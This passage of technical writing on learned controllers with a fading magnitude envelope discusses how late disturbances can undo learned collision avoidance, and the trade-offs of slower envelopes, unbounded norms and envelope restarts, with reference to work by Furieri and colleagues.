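After 100 steps, only about 0.6 per cent of the original magnitude is left, and the plant behaves almost as if nothing had been learned. The base controller still brings the state back, so the guarantee holds. But in the corridor the base controller lets the vehicles collide, so a late gust could undo the collision avoidance that training was meant to add.

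A slower envelope only delays the fading. With 0.999ᵗ, 90 per cent of the magnitude remains after 100 steps, but less than 0.01 per cent after 10,000. With p = ∞, the magnitude does not need to fade, because a constant magnitude is bounded. However, the guarantee then covers only bounded motion, and a policy with magnitude 1 could hold this plant at x = 2 indefinitely by always pushing outwards.

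An engineer could also restart the envelope after a large deviation. A fixed number of restarts keeps the total finite, so the proof still applies. But if every deviation may trigger a restart, the magnitude depends on the state, and a bad direction network could keep causing deviations that restart the envelope.

Furieri and colleagues don't discuss late disturbances. The problem probably doesn't show up in their corridor task, because most of the steering happens soon after the start, when the magnitude is still large, and because the discounted cost gives later steps less weight.

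Two later papers keep the separate direction term but drive the command differently. In Cao and Furieri's version, reconstructed disturbances set the magnitude, so a late disturbance produces a new response. In Furieri's 2026 controller, a sudden push makes the plant's state differ from the internal copy, and this difference excites the learned memory again. Both need a model of the plant, which Cao and Furieri call a mild assumption in many real settings.
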